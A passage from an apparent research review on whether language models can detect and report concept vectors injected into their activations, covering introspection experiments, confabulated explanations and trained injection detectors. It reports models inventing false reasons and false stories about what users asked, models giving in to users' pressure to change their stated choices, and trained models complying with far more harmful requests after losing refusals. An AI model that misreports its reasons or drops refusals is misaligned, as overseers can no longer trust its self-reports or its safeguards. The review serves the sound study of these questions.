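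Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found 0.61 bits when the prompt accurately described the intervention and gave no further help. Adding the document that explains how a model could introspect raised this to 1.05 bits. For comparison, narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about six takes 0.61 bits, and narrowing them to about four takes 1.05 (own arithmetic). The highest figure, 1.66 bits, came from a poetically worded question with a text about the history of introspection in psychology. All 24 prompts gave at least 0.52 bits.

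Mutual information can be high even when the answers are wrong. If a model always answered "truth" for "love" and "love" for "truth", its answers would carry full information about those two concepts while naming both wrongly. The table therefore shows the results for each concept, using the prompt that gave 1.05 bits. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that each concept is injected equally often.

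| Concept | Chosen when injected | Share of all answers | How often this answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 38% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |

The model picked "programming" almost every time it was the injected concept, but it also picked it for many other concepts, so a "programming" answer was right only about a quarter of the time. A "love" answer was much more likely to be right, although the model missed "love" in most of the trials where it was injected. Averaged over the nine concepts, the model put 30% of its probability on the right answer, compared with 11% for guessing.

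"Programming" and "truth" together made up 75% of this model's answers, a bias similar to the larger Qwen's towards "apple". Such a bias can produce a high hit rate, so judging a named concept requires knowing how often the model names it when something else was injected.

### Access to content or a trace that lingers

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the stored keys and values keep information about the injected concept after the vector is gone, and call the finding striking. But they object that an effect can last without the model recognising it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit in the latest version of their paper.

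The dispute is easier to follow with three possible explanations of a correct name side by side:

- **Push:** the vector makes the word itself more likely.
- **Persistence:** the concept stays active in the stored keys and values, and the model picks the option that matches it.
- **Recognition:** the model registers that an unusual concept is present and reports which one it is.

In the Qwen experiment, shuffling the list and removing the vector rule out a simple push toward the answer, but persistence is consistent with all the results. If the opening turn had contained a paragraph about love, the model could have matched it to "love" on the list without noticing anything about its own state. An injection may leave traces similar to those of such a paragraph, even though the text never mentions love.

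Persistence also explains a related result from Lindsey. He injected a concept only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked each Claude model what word it was thinking about. A judge then picked which of ten words best matched the reply. For every model, the judge picked the injected concept substantially more often than the 10% expected by chance, and the models could still copy out the sentence when asked. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since a model could use different attention heads to fetch the text and the injected concept.

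Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that detection and identification are related. Across their 24 prompts, those that made the model more likely to say "yes" after an injection also tended to produce answers with more information about the concept (correlation 0.68). But a prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything also scores high on the first measure, and the most informative answers came under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

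The difference in tasks may explain why one group found information about the concept while the other found wrong answers such as "apple". Choosing from nine options needs far less information than producing a word unprompted, much as people can recognise a name on a list that they couldn't recall. Qwen3-235B might have enough information about "avalanches" to pick it from a list, but still say "apple" when it has to come up with a word. In that case, its detection could be content-agnostic even though the model had information about the content elsewhere that it didn't use in its free answer.

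An experiment could separate persistence from recognition by keeping the injection and the shuffled list from the Qwen experiment, dropping all mention of injections, and asking which of the nine words best suits the conversation so far. If the answers carried about as much information as before, the model wouldn't need to recognise an injection to choose the right number. If the information appeared only when the question was about injected thoughts, that would be much better evidence that the model was reporting on its own state.

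## Judging the explanation the model adds

When a model correctly reports an injection and names the concept, those two claims take up only a few words of its reply. The rest describes how the thought felt, where it came from or why it came up. Lindsey's grading rules don't cover whether any of this is true, so a reply can count as a success even if the model made up most of it.

### One successful report, claim by claim

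When Lindsey injected the vector for "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model reported detecting an injected thought. It wrote that constellations had suddenly come to mind, and it described Orion and the Big Dipper as vivid. It added that someone seemed to have "turned on" the concept, and that nothing in the conversation gave it a reason to think about stars.

| Claim | Status | What we know about it |
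|---|---|---|
| There is an injected thought | Verified | Lindsey added a vector |
| It is about constellations | Verified | He chose the concept |
| It is about Orion and the Big Dipper | Unverified | He made the vector from a request to talk about constellations in general |
| It is sudden and vivid | Unverified | He measured neither |
| Someone else put it there | True, but unverified as introspection | The prompt announces that a researcher may do this |
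| Nothing in the conversation explains it | True, but unverified as introspection | Anyone who reads the prompt can see this |

An explanation can be confabulated even if it is true. A model that says it has an injected thought may add that someone put it there. This is correct when a thought was injected, but once the model has answered "yes", it can infer the rest of the explanation from the prompt.

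In Lindsey's "all caps" example, Opus 4.1 called the injected thought "overly intense". Lindsey treats the model's detection of the thought and its naming of the topic as verified, but suspects that the intensity is an embellishment. The model also claimed emotional responses when the vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation" were injected, but his experiment was not designed to test those claims.

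A model can write a convincing continuation of "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It feels" using only what it learned from training text and the wording of the prompt. The training text includes many descriptions of intrusive thoughts, which tend to present them as sudden, vivid and foreign. The prompt adds the ideas of a mind, a thought and a researcher who inserts it.

Some of the phrases look like stock material. Under the "dust" and "poetry" vectors, Opus 4.1 also wrote that the thought didn't fit the conversation. Under "algorithms", it compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools, which is close to the image it used for constellations. Since these phrases recur when the concept changes, they can't come from the concept's content, but they could still come from something all injections share.

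Details that fit the injected concept are not reliable evidence of introspection either. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it described concert halls made of "pure cognitive structure" in which its thoughts echoed. A vector that makes the model more likely to write about amphitheaters also makes it more likely to write about echoes.

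### Putting a word in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to account for a word they had not chosen. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then prefilled the reply with a random word, which means he wrote that part of the reply himself. In one case the sentence described a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and the prefilled word was "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Opus 4.1 usually apologised and called it an accident.

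He then ran the same conversation again, but injected the "bread" vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. This time the model accepted the word as its own. According to Anthropic's summary, it claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting, then backed away from this explanation as too strange. In a second example, the model invented a more plausible reason and stood by it.

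Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. He used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each response described the word as unintended, and he calls the fraction that did the "apology rate."

| Concept injected | Where | Effect on apologies | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | The model usually apologises | The normal response |
| The prefilled word | The sentence, before the prefill | Fewer apologies | Whether earlier activations affect the answer |
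| An unrelated word | The sentence, before the prefill | Smaller effect than the matching word | Whether any injection would do |
| The prefilled word | The question, after the prefill | No similar drop | Whether the concept only has to be active when the model answers |

He graphs the rates and calls the drop significant within a certain range of layers. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval around any one rate can extend 14 percentage points either way (my calculation). A reply that first claimed the word and then backed away, as in the "bread" example, did not count as an apology, so the drop includes some half-hearted claims.

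Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops. Many other models showed smaller ones, but Lindsey took each model's largest drop over all layers and strengths, and the largest of many noisy differences would be positive by chance alone. In Opus 4.1, the effect peaked at a layer slightly past the middle. It was absent at the layer two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

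The injection may instead have changed how the model processed the sentence. If the later layers processed the crooked painting as related to bread, "bread" would be a reasonable response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which rules out a complete overwriting of the text, but a model may be able to copy words correctly while processing their meaning differently. Under either explanation, the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, because the visible text was the same in every condition.

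The fixed text matters because models can also disown a prefill by reading it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged inserted text that opposed its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false positives. Whether it flagged the text depended mainly on how well the style matched its own.

In a later experiment, G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) changed Llama-3.1-70B's stored activations after it had answered. They asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Without a prefill, it correctly reported none. When they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a matching prompt that asked about haggis, the model wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this error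 for all eight subjects they tried, though not at every point in the reply.

The opposite swap hid real prefills. In five subjects, the model had given "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. After G. and Lindsey swapped in the keys and values from a prompt that matched the prefilled text, the probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the replacement prompt names haggis, so the swap also changes what the model has stored about the question. An answer about apples doesn't fit a request for haggis, and the model could infer a prefill from that mismatch without checking a stored intention. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on stored activations, but doesn't establish what those activations represent.

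### A grounded verdict and an invented reason

The "bread" reply combines a verdict, that the model meant to say the word, with a reason, the short story. They seem to have different origins:

injected "bread" + prefilled word → "I meant to say it"

"I meant to say it" + visible text → the short story

Lindsey's controls support the first line. When he changed the injection but not the text, the model's verdict changed, so the model was using an internal state. But he injected a concept, not the memory of a story, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had been thinking of a story. The simplest explanation for the story is the second line, that the model accepted the word and then wrote something to make sense of it.

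The verdict is also false, because the model did not choose the word. The verdict is grounded in a state that the researcher planted. A report can therefore depend on an internal state in the right way and still mislead if someone has tampered with that state.

Researchers can test whether a model can report a real reason by supplying one in advance. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers had models make secret choices in a game. When a choice came only from random sampling, the models' later explanations matched whichever choice had been sampled. When the researchers set both the choice and the reason beforehand, the models gave that reason. So a model can report a reason available to it, but it can also make one up for a choice that had none.

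Reasoning that comes before an answer isn't necessarily more reliable than an explanation given after it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards wrong answers and examined the reasoning that preceded them. Some of it was confabulated, and some didn't support the answer.

### Inventing a different request

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, made models give false accounts of what the user had asked. The six open models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. Ou asked for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, and altered the activations to resemble those of a model about to write about another, such as a quark. The prompt's text didn't change.

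The models reasoned about the injected topic from the start. When Ou made them quote the request word for word, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. Four models produced enough finished poems to score, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

Ou then added warnings to the prompt. In the table, the haiku figures cover those four models, with 96 poems per row. The last column covers one model with 7 billion parameters.

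| Warning | Haiku about the requested topic only | Haiku about both topics | Reasoning invents a story about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – |
| Something is off | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Re-read the request and check its subject | 4% | 13% | 33% |
| The user asked for the true topic, given by name | 3% | 5% | 46% |

In these stories, the user has made a mistake or changed their mind. For example, a user asked for a haiku about blockchain, and Ou injected the topic of mitochondria. The model reasoned that "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", but wrote about mitochondria anyway. In the other 71% of warned cases, the model kept to the injected topic without a story.

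The stories appear to become more common as the warning becomes more explicit, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to about 2, 8 and 11 cases out of 24 (own arithmetic), and the cases come from only eight pairs of topics. Deciding what counts as an invented story is also difficult, and a human coder and the judge model disagreed on 3 of 24 cases.

None of the models recognised that someone had altered its activations. In a smaller test, Ou told some of them directly that they had been modified, and they still wrote about the injected topic. This is compatible with Lindsey's results, because he explained injections in his prompt and asked about them, and Opus 4.1 rarely showed awareness without that explanation.

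Ou suggests another reason for the difference. A model might notice an injected concept because it doesn't fit the input, but here the alteration changed the model's record of the input, leaving nothing to compare the concept with. This is plausible but untested, and Ou's models are much smaller than those that report injections best. The result also may not apply to ordinary concept injection, because when Ou added vectors made in much the same way as Lindsey's, the model usually stayed on the requested topic or repeated itself.

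How much of this is confabulation is debatable. If the model's record of the request actually contains "quark", then its claim that the user asked for a quark haiku accurately reports a corrupted record. Ou acknowledges this objection and responds with two controls. In one, Ou altered only a later, neutral instruction and left the request and the warning untouched. The model still misquoted the topic in 7 of 8 cases. In the other, Ou wrote the wrong topic into the prompt as an ordinary request, without any injection, and added the warning that named the original topic. The model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases, so it can normally accept this kind of correction.

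These controls suggest that the model is doing more than misreading a word. Even so, "confabulation" is a poor description of a model silently adopting the wrong topic, and Ou bases the comparison with human confabulation on what the models do when they are faced with a warning. The term fits better when the model says that a user made a mistake or changed their mind, because no user did. Given the information the model has, a correction by the user is a reasonable guess at why there are two topics, but the guess becomes confabulation when the model presents it as something that happened.

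### Human confabulation

The term "confabulation" comes from the study of people. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour and believe them.

Healthy people can also give false explanations for their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

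Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated choice blindness in 2005. They asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other, and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu repeated the procedure with answers written by AI systems. The 50 participants missed 91% of 200 swaps, and their justifications after missed swaps were no different in length or timing from their justifications for real choices.

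A third comparison comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's right hemisphere a snowy scene and his left hemisphere a chicken's claw. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he pointed to a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

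The comparison holds for the invented reasons, because the patient's explanation about the chicken shed and Opus 4.1's about the short story both account for something without reporting its real cause. Both sound like true explanations, so confidence and detail are poor guides to whether a reason is real.

The comparison holds less well for choice blindness. The nearest equivalent of a swapped photograph is a prefilled word with no injection, since both replace the outcome. Most people accept the swap, but Opus 4.1 usually denied intending the word. It accepted "bread" only after Lindsey also altered the activations preceding the word. In that respect the model is closer to the split-brain patient, whose speech has no access to the real cause.

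Models can also reread the conversation, which people in these experiments could not do. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When Wu limited the first reply to a choice without reasons, the acceptance rate of one model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It had apparently been using its written reasons to detect the error.

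A false account from a model may also be a way of agreeing with the user. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change those choices, the median model did so 91.4% of the time, even though most could identify what they had chosen. The clinical term "confabulation" implies that the patient believes the explanation. These experiments don't establish that a model believes its own, so for models the definition should say only that the explanation is "sincere-sounding".

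### Testing the details

A researcher has to test each descriptive detail in the model's explanation separately, by changing the thing it describes and leaving everything else alone. Checking whether the details change with the injected concept isn't enough, because the injected vector also changes which words the model is likely to use.

| Detail in the report | What to change | What should happen if the detail is grounded |
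|---|---|---|
| "Overly intense" | The injection strength, with the same concept | The model says it more often at higher strengths |
| "It came from outside" | The source of the concept: an injection or the text of the prompt | The model says it only after an injection |
| "It appeared suddenly" | The point at which the injection begins | The description follows the starting point |
| "Specifically Orion" | The vector: one for Orion, one for another constellation | The named constellation changes |
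| "I said it because of a story" | The reason, supplied in advance | The model gives the supplied reason |

A test of whether the model's report of intensity is grounded should use a neutral concept, such as milk. An "all caps" vector may lead the model to write "intense" because capital letters suggest shouting. A grounded answer is at least possible, since Llama-3.1-8B could often identify the stronger of two injections when Hahami and colleagues injected them into early layers.

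The next check is whether the same details appear in control trials. Models that deny an injection don't go on to describe one, so the researcher has to write the opening of the reply, such as "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It feels", with and without an injection. The useful measure is

P(detail | injection, scripted opening) − P(detail | no injection, scripted opening)

Suppose a model goes on to call the thought vivid in 40% of injection trials and 38% of control trials. Then "vivid" carries almost no information about the injection, even if it seems apt in a single transcript. The replies should be sampled at temperature 1, unlike the transcripts Lindsey prints.

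The last check applies the text-only observer to the description instead of the "yes", by testing whether someone with only the text could have written the same description. A researcher can give an unmodified copy of the model the prompt and the bare answer, "Yes, it is about constellations", and ask it to fill in the rest. If the copy also mentions Orion, the Big Dipper and a concept that someone has switched on, those details are no evidence of access to an internal state.

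## Judging models trained to report injections

Most of the models discussed so far weren't trained to notice injections. Training on labelled examples can remove nearly all of the default denials and help models name the right concept far more often. It also introduces new errors, mostly under conditions that the training examples didn't cover.

### Training on injections and controls

The most detailed attempt to train models to report injections is *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025). In the first version of the paper, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 0.4% of trials before training, with 6.7% false positives. After training, it succeeded on 85% of trials with unseen concepts at moderate injection strengths. A later version covers seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

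They made concept vectors by nearly the same recipe as Lindsey and added each one at a single token, the last of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model. They then trained an adapter for each model on 500 concepts, using this mix of examples:

| Share | What happens in the example | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A concept vector is present | Say "yes" and name the concept |
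| 25% | A concept vector is present, but the prompt suggests another concept | Go by the activations, not the prompt |
| 12.5% | A random vector of the same length is present | Say "no" |
| 12.5% | Nothing is added | Say "no" |

The training data also included an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. The next table shows results for six of the models on 121 unseen concepts.

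| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct name after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models made a false report in this test. Their denials are also much better evidence that nothing was injected. If half of the trials contain an injection, the chance that a trial contained one when the trained Qwen2.5-32B answered "no" is about 4% (own arithmetic), compared with 47% for the ordinary Gemma3-27B.

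The unseen concepts include abstract nouns, verbs, computer code and words in 13 languages. The training concepts also included abstract nouns, verbs, technical terms and foreign words, so the test mostly covers new examples of the kinds of concepts used in training. The main test question, "Do you detect any injected thoughts?", also came from the training set.

Training also changes how the models get the concept wrong. All five answer templates for a "yes" name a concept, as in "Anomaly detected: {concept}", and none is for noticing something the model can't identify. The trained Qwen2.5-32B fails to name the right concept in about a quarter of its detections (own arithmetic), and the templates encourage it to name a concept anyway. They do leave out the invented descriptions of how a thought felt, because every answer is a single short sentence.

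### False reports and missed injections

The false-positive rate of zero comes from 125 control trials per model, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4% (own arithmetic). When Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied the token at which they injected, the trained Gemma 2 9B falsely reported an injection in 4% to 6% of control trials. The rate was 5% even for the last token, which is the position used in the main test. If a model detected 84% of injections, gave false positives in 5% of controls, and received an injection in one trial out of a hundred, only about 15% of its "yes" answers would be correct (own arithmetic).

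Results also varied between training runs. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on injections a quarter of the way through the model, it reported an injection whether or not there was one. Llama 3 8B detected 43.3% of injections in the main test but 88% in the comparison of layers, although the injections were at about the same depth in both. A training method that has worked before can therefore still produce an unreliable adapter.

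The trained Gemma answered "no" to 94% of random vectors, which the paper counts as correct. But those vectors did change the model's activations, so this report counts them as missed injections. The training taught the model to miss them. That is reasonable if the aim is to report concepts, but if the aim is to detect tampering, it leaves some tampering undetected.

Text can also make a model miss an injection. In one test, the prompt discussed one concept, such as cats, while the injected vector represented another, such as dogs. Gemma answered correctly in 70% of these trials. It never named the concept from the text, so its errors were denials that anything had been injected.

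### Loss of refusals and other abilities

With no vector injected, the trained Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. When a vector that promotes compliance was injected at the highest strength, the trained model complied with 55%, compared with 19% before training. So the ability to report a vector didn't help the model resist it.

The same was true of factual questions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors for wrong answers into five models, and the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained versions. Some of the difference arises because strong vectors garble the untrained versions' replies, while the trained versions stay fluent and give the wrong answer.

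General ability also declined, most severely in Gemma 2 9B. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the adapter at 70% strength raised these scores to 67.0% and 66.5%, but reduced detection to 77%.

The loss of refusals may explain some of the trained models' improvement in detection, because suppressing refusals was enough to raise detection sharply in Gemma3-27B. It would not easily explain why the trained models name the concept so well. One could check by training a second adapter on ordinary instructions until the model loses refusals to the same extent, then measuring how many injections it reports.

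### One vector that raises detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a much smaller change. Macar and colleagues left all of Gemma3-27B's weights as they were and trained a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP:

new output = old output + b

The vector b is the same on every trial, with or without an injection. It was trained on 400 concepts, with "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word {concept}" as the target response for injection trials and a plain denial as the target for controls.

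On 100 unseen concepts, the best vector, added at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the joint rate of detection and identification by 54.7. False positives stayed at 0%. Since detection can't exceed 100%, it must have been at most 25.3% without the vector in this comparison. Gemma reached 38.2% at the main setting, so the gain would be smaller there.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector b brings out an ability the model already has. Because b is constant, it contains no information about which trials have an injection. The model's existing weights must supply that information, and b can only change how the model uses it. The vector also helps with injections in layers after the one where it acts, and the layers at which injection works best stay much the same. The main gate feature, which normally promotes "no", becomes less active. Macar and colleagues describe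 the effect as a "more assertive reporting style" that depends on whether there is an injection.

I find this the best evidence that training can let something the model already detects affect its answer. It doesn't show what the model was detecting. A constant vector can make it easier for the model to report a general sensitivity to unusual activations without giving it knowledge of its own state. Macar and colleagues say it is uncertain whether better reports of injections would mean better reports of other internal states, such as deception.

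### Training models to locate an injection

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* avoids the yes-or-no question, which its tests had found to be biased in a small model. Its training examples are trials of the ten-sentence task described earlier. After the scripted opening, the researchers train an adapter to supply the number of the altered sentence, minimising

loss = −log p(correct sentence number)

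The layer and strength of the injection varied from example to example. The table gives accuracy on unseen concepts, averaged over layers and strengths. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on concept vectors | Trained on random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 16.8% |

The larger models gained less, but the averages may understate what they learned. According to the training details, the training injections went no deeper than layer 15, which covers nearly all of Llama-1B but only about half of Llama-8B's 32 layers. The tests covered the whole depth of each model. Training at layer 3 alone also gave worse results, averaging 28.2% for Llama-1B.

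The researchers also asked the models which of two injections was stronger, a question they had not seen in training. In one version of the training, Llama-1B's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance is 50%, so on average the model went from choosing the weaker injection too often to doing about as well as guessing, though the researchers treat the gain as transfer to a new task. Llama-1B's rise from 49.9% to 100% at its most favourable layer and strengths is more persuasive, although that is the best result from many settings.

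The training reduced general ability only slightly. Llama-1B's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, and its score on a test of commonsense reasoning hardly changed. The published checks don't cover refusals.

This training can't be expected to reduce false positives, because every example contains an injection and the scripted reply always begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Training would not penalize a model for giving that opening in control trials too. A trained model's false-positive rate therefore needs to be measured before anyone relies on its answers to the yes-or-no question.

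### An opened path or a narrow detector

Training might teach a model to report an internal signal it already had, or it might create a new detector for one kind of disturbance. Either would produce high scores on new concepts whose vectors are computed the same way as those used in training.

Theory shows how little a narrow detector would need. Fonseca Rivera and Africa assume that activations at a given point vary in a bell curve around an expected value μ. The best test for a known vector v is then to compute

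score = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and report an injection when the score passes a threshold. Here h is the activation and Σ describes how activations normally vary together. The formula measures how far the activation has moved in the direction of v, allowing for normal variation. Nothing in it represents the model's own state, so it resembles the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined.

The trained Gemma 2 9B behaves roughly like a set of such detectors. Its detection rate rises with injection strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The rate also depends on the vector's direction. The researchers made new vectors by ten methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to vectors made with the training recipe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

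| Method for making the vector | Similarity to the training recipe | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

This is strong evidence against a general ability to notice altered activations. The random directions are the least informative, because the model was trained to ignore them. The two component methods are more informative, but a vector with a similarity of 0.29 may not represent much of the concept either. The fairest test would use vectors that reliably make the model talk about the concept but point in a very different direction from those in training.

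Fonseca Rivera and Africa also conclude that training redirects an existing computation. In the trained Gemma, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turn towards one shared direction in the last layers. When they added the change predicted for the final layers directly, the probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost the same as under a real injection (0.502). Adding a raw concept vector at the same point gave 0.326. The untrained model also transforms injected vectors in a predictable way, but towards a different direction, which doesn't trigger a report in the trained model.

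That doesn't show that the untrained model was detecting anything. In any network, a change in early layers affects later ones, often predictably, and training could give the model a new ability to report those effects. Macar and colleagues' constant vector is stronger evidence of a hidden ability because it changes no weights.

Four further tests would help to separate the two readings, and researchers have run only some of them.

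| Test | What a narrow detector would do | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of vector | Miss those that differ from the training vectors | Gemma 2 9B misses them, and training on random vectors barely helps Llama models locate concepts |
| New question wordings | Fail when the question no longer resembles the training prompts | Little tested; Llama-1B's comparison of strengths is the nearest result |
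| Prompt manipulations in place of injections | Report an injection if the prompt produces similar activations | No public result for these trained models |
| States that nobody injected | Show no improvement | No public result for these trained models |

The third test could be especially revealing because the concept vectors come from prompts that ask the model to talk about a concept. A prompt that makes the model dwell on sushi may therefore produce much of the sushi vector without any injection, and a detector for that vector would then give a false report. The test in which text about cats hid a dog vector doesn't show whether this happens, because every trial in it contained an injection.

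The fourth test requires a natural state that can be measured independently. One option is to choose questions where a model assigns nearly equal probability to two answers, record those probabilities, and ask the model how close the choice was. Improvement in those reports after training on injections would be good evidence of a more general path. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* leaves open whether the training transfers to natural states.

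### Trained models as positive controls

A trained model can be useful even if it is only a narrow detector, because it can serve as a positive control. When an experiment finds no sign that a model detects injections, the fault may lie in the prompt, the software that reads the answers or the scoring. Running a trained model known to succeed through the same procedure helps rule out such faults.

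To check his null result on eight open models, Ferrara ran a model trained to report this class of intervention through the same pipeline, using directions that had not appeared in its training. The model classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 controls correctly, for a d' of 5.15. The null result therefore wasn't due to a pipeline that couldn't detect accurate reports.

The figure of 5.15 is the highest that 100 trials of each kind can give with the usual half-trial adjustment:

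Φ⁻¹(0.995) − Φ⁻¹(0.005) = 2.576 + 2.576 ≈ 5.15

A perfect score doesn't measure how far above the test's ceiling the model's ability lies. With no errors in 100 trials, the true miss and false-positive rates could each still be as high as 3%, which would put d' at about 3.8 (own arithmetic).

A perfect positive control also can't show that the pipeline would detect a weak ability. Ferrara relies on the large number of trials and his equivalence test for that. An adapter at reduced strength would be a useful intermediate control, since Gemma 2 9B detected 43% of injections with its adapter at half strength and 77% at 70% strength. The control should also use the same kind of intervention as the main experiment, because success with added directions doesn't show that the pipeline would register a report of a disabled attention head. Trained models answer in short, uniform sentences, so they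 are a weak test of software that must also process the rambling replies of untrained models.
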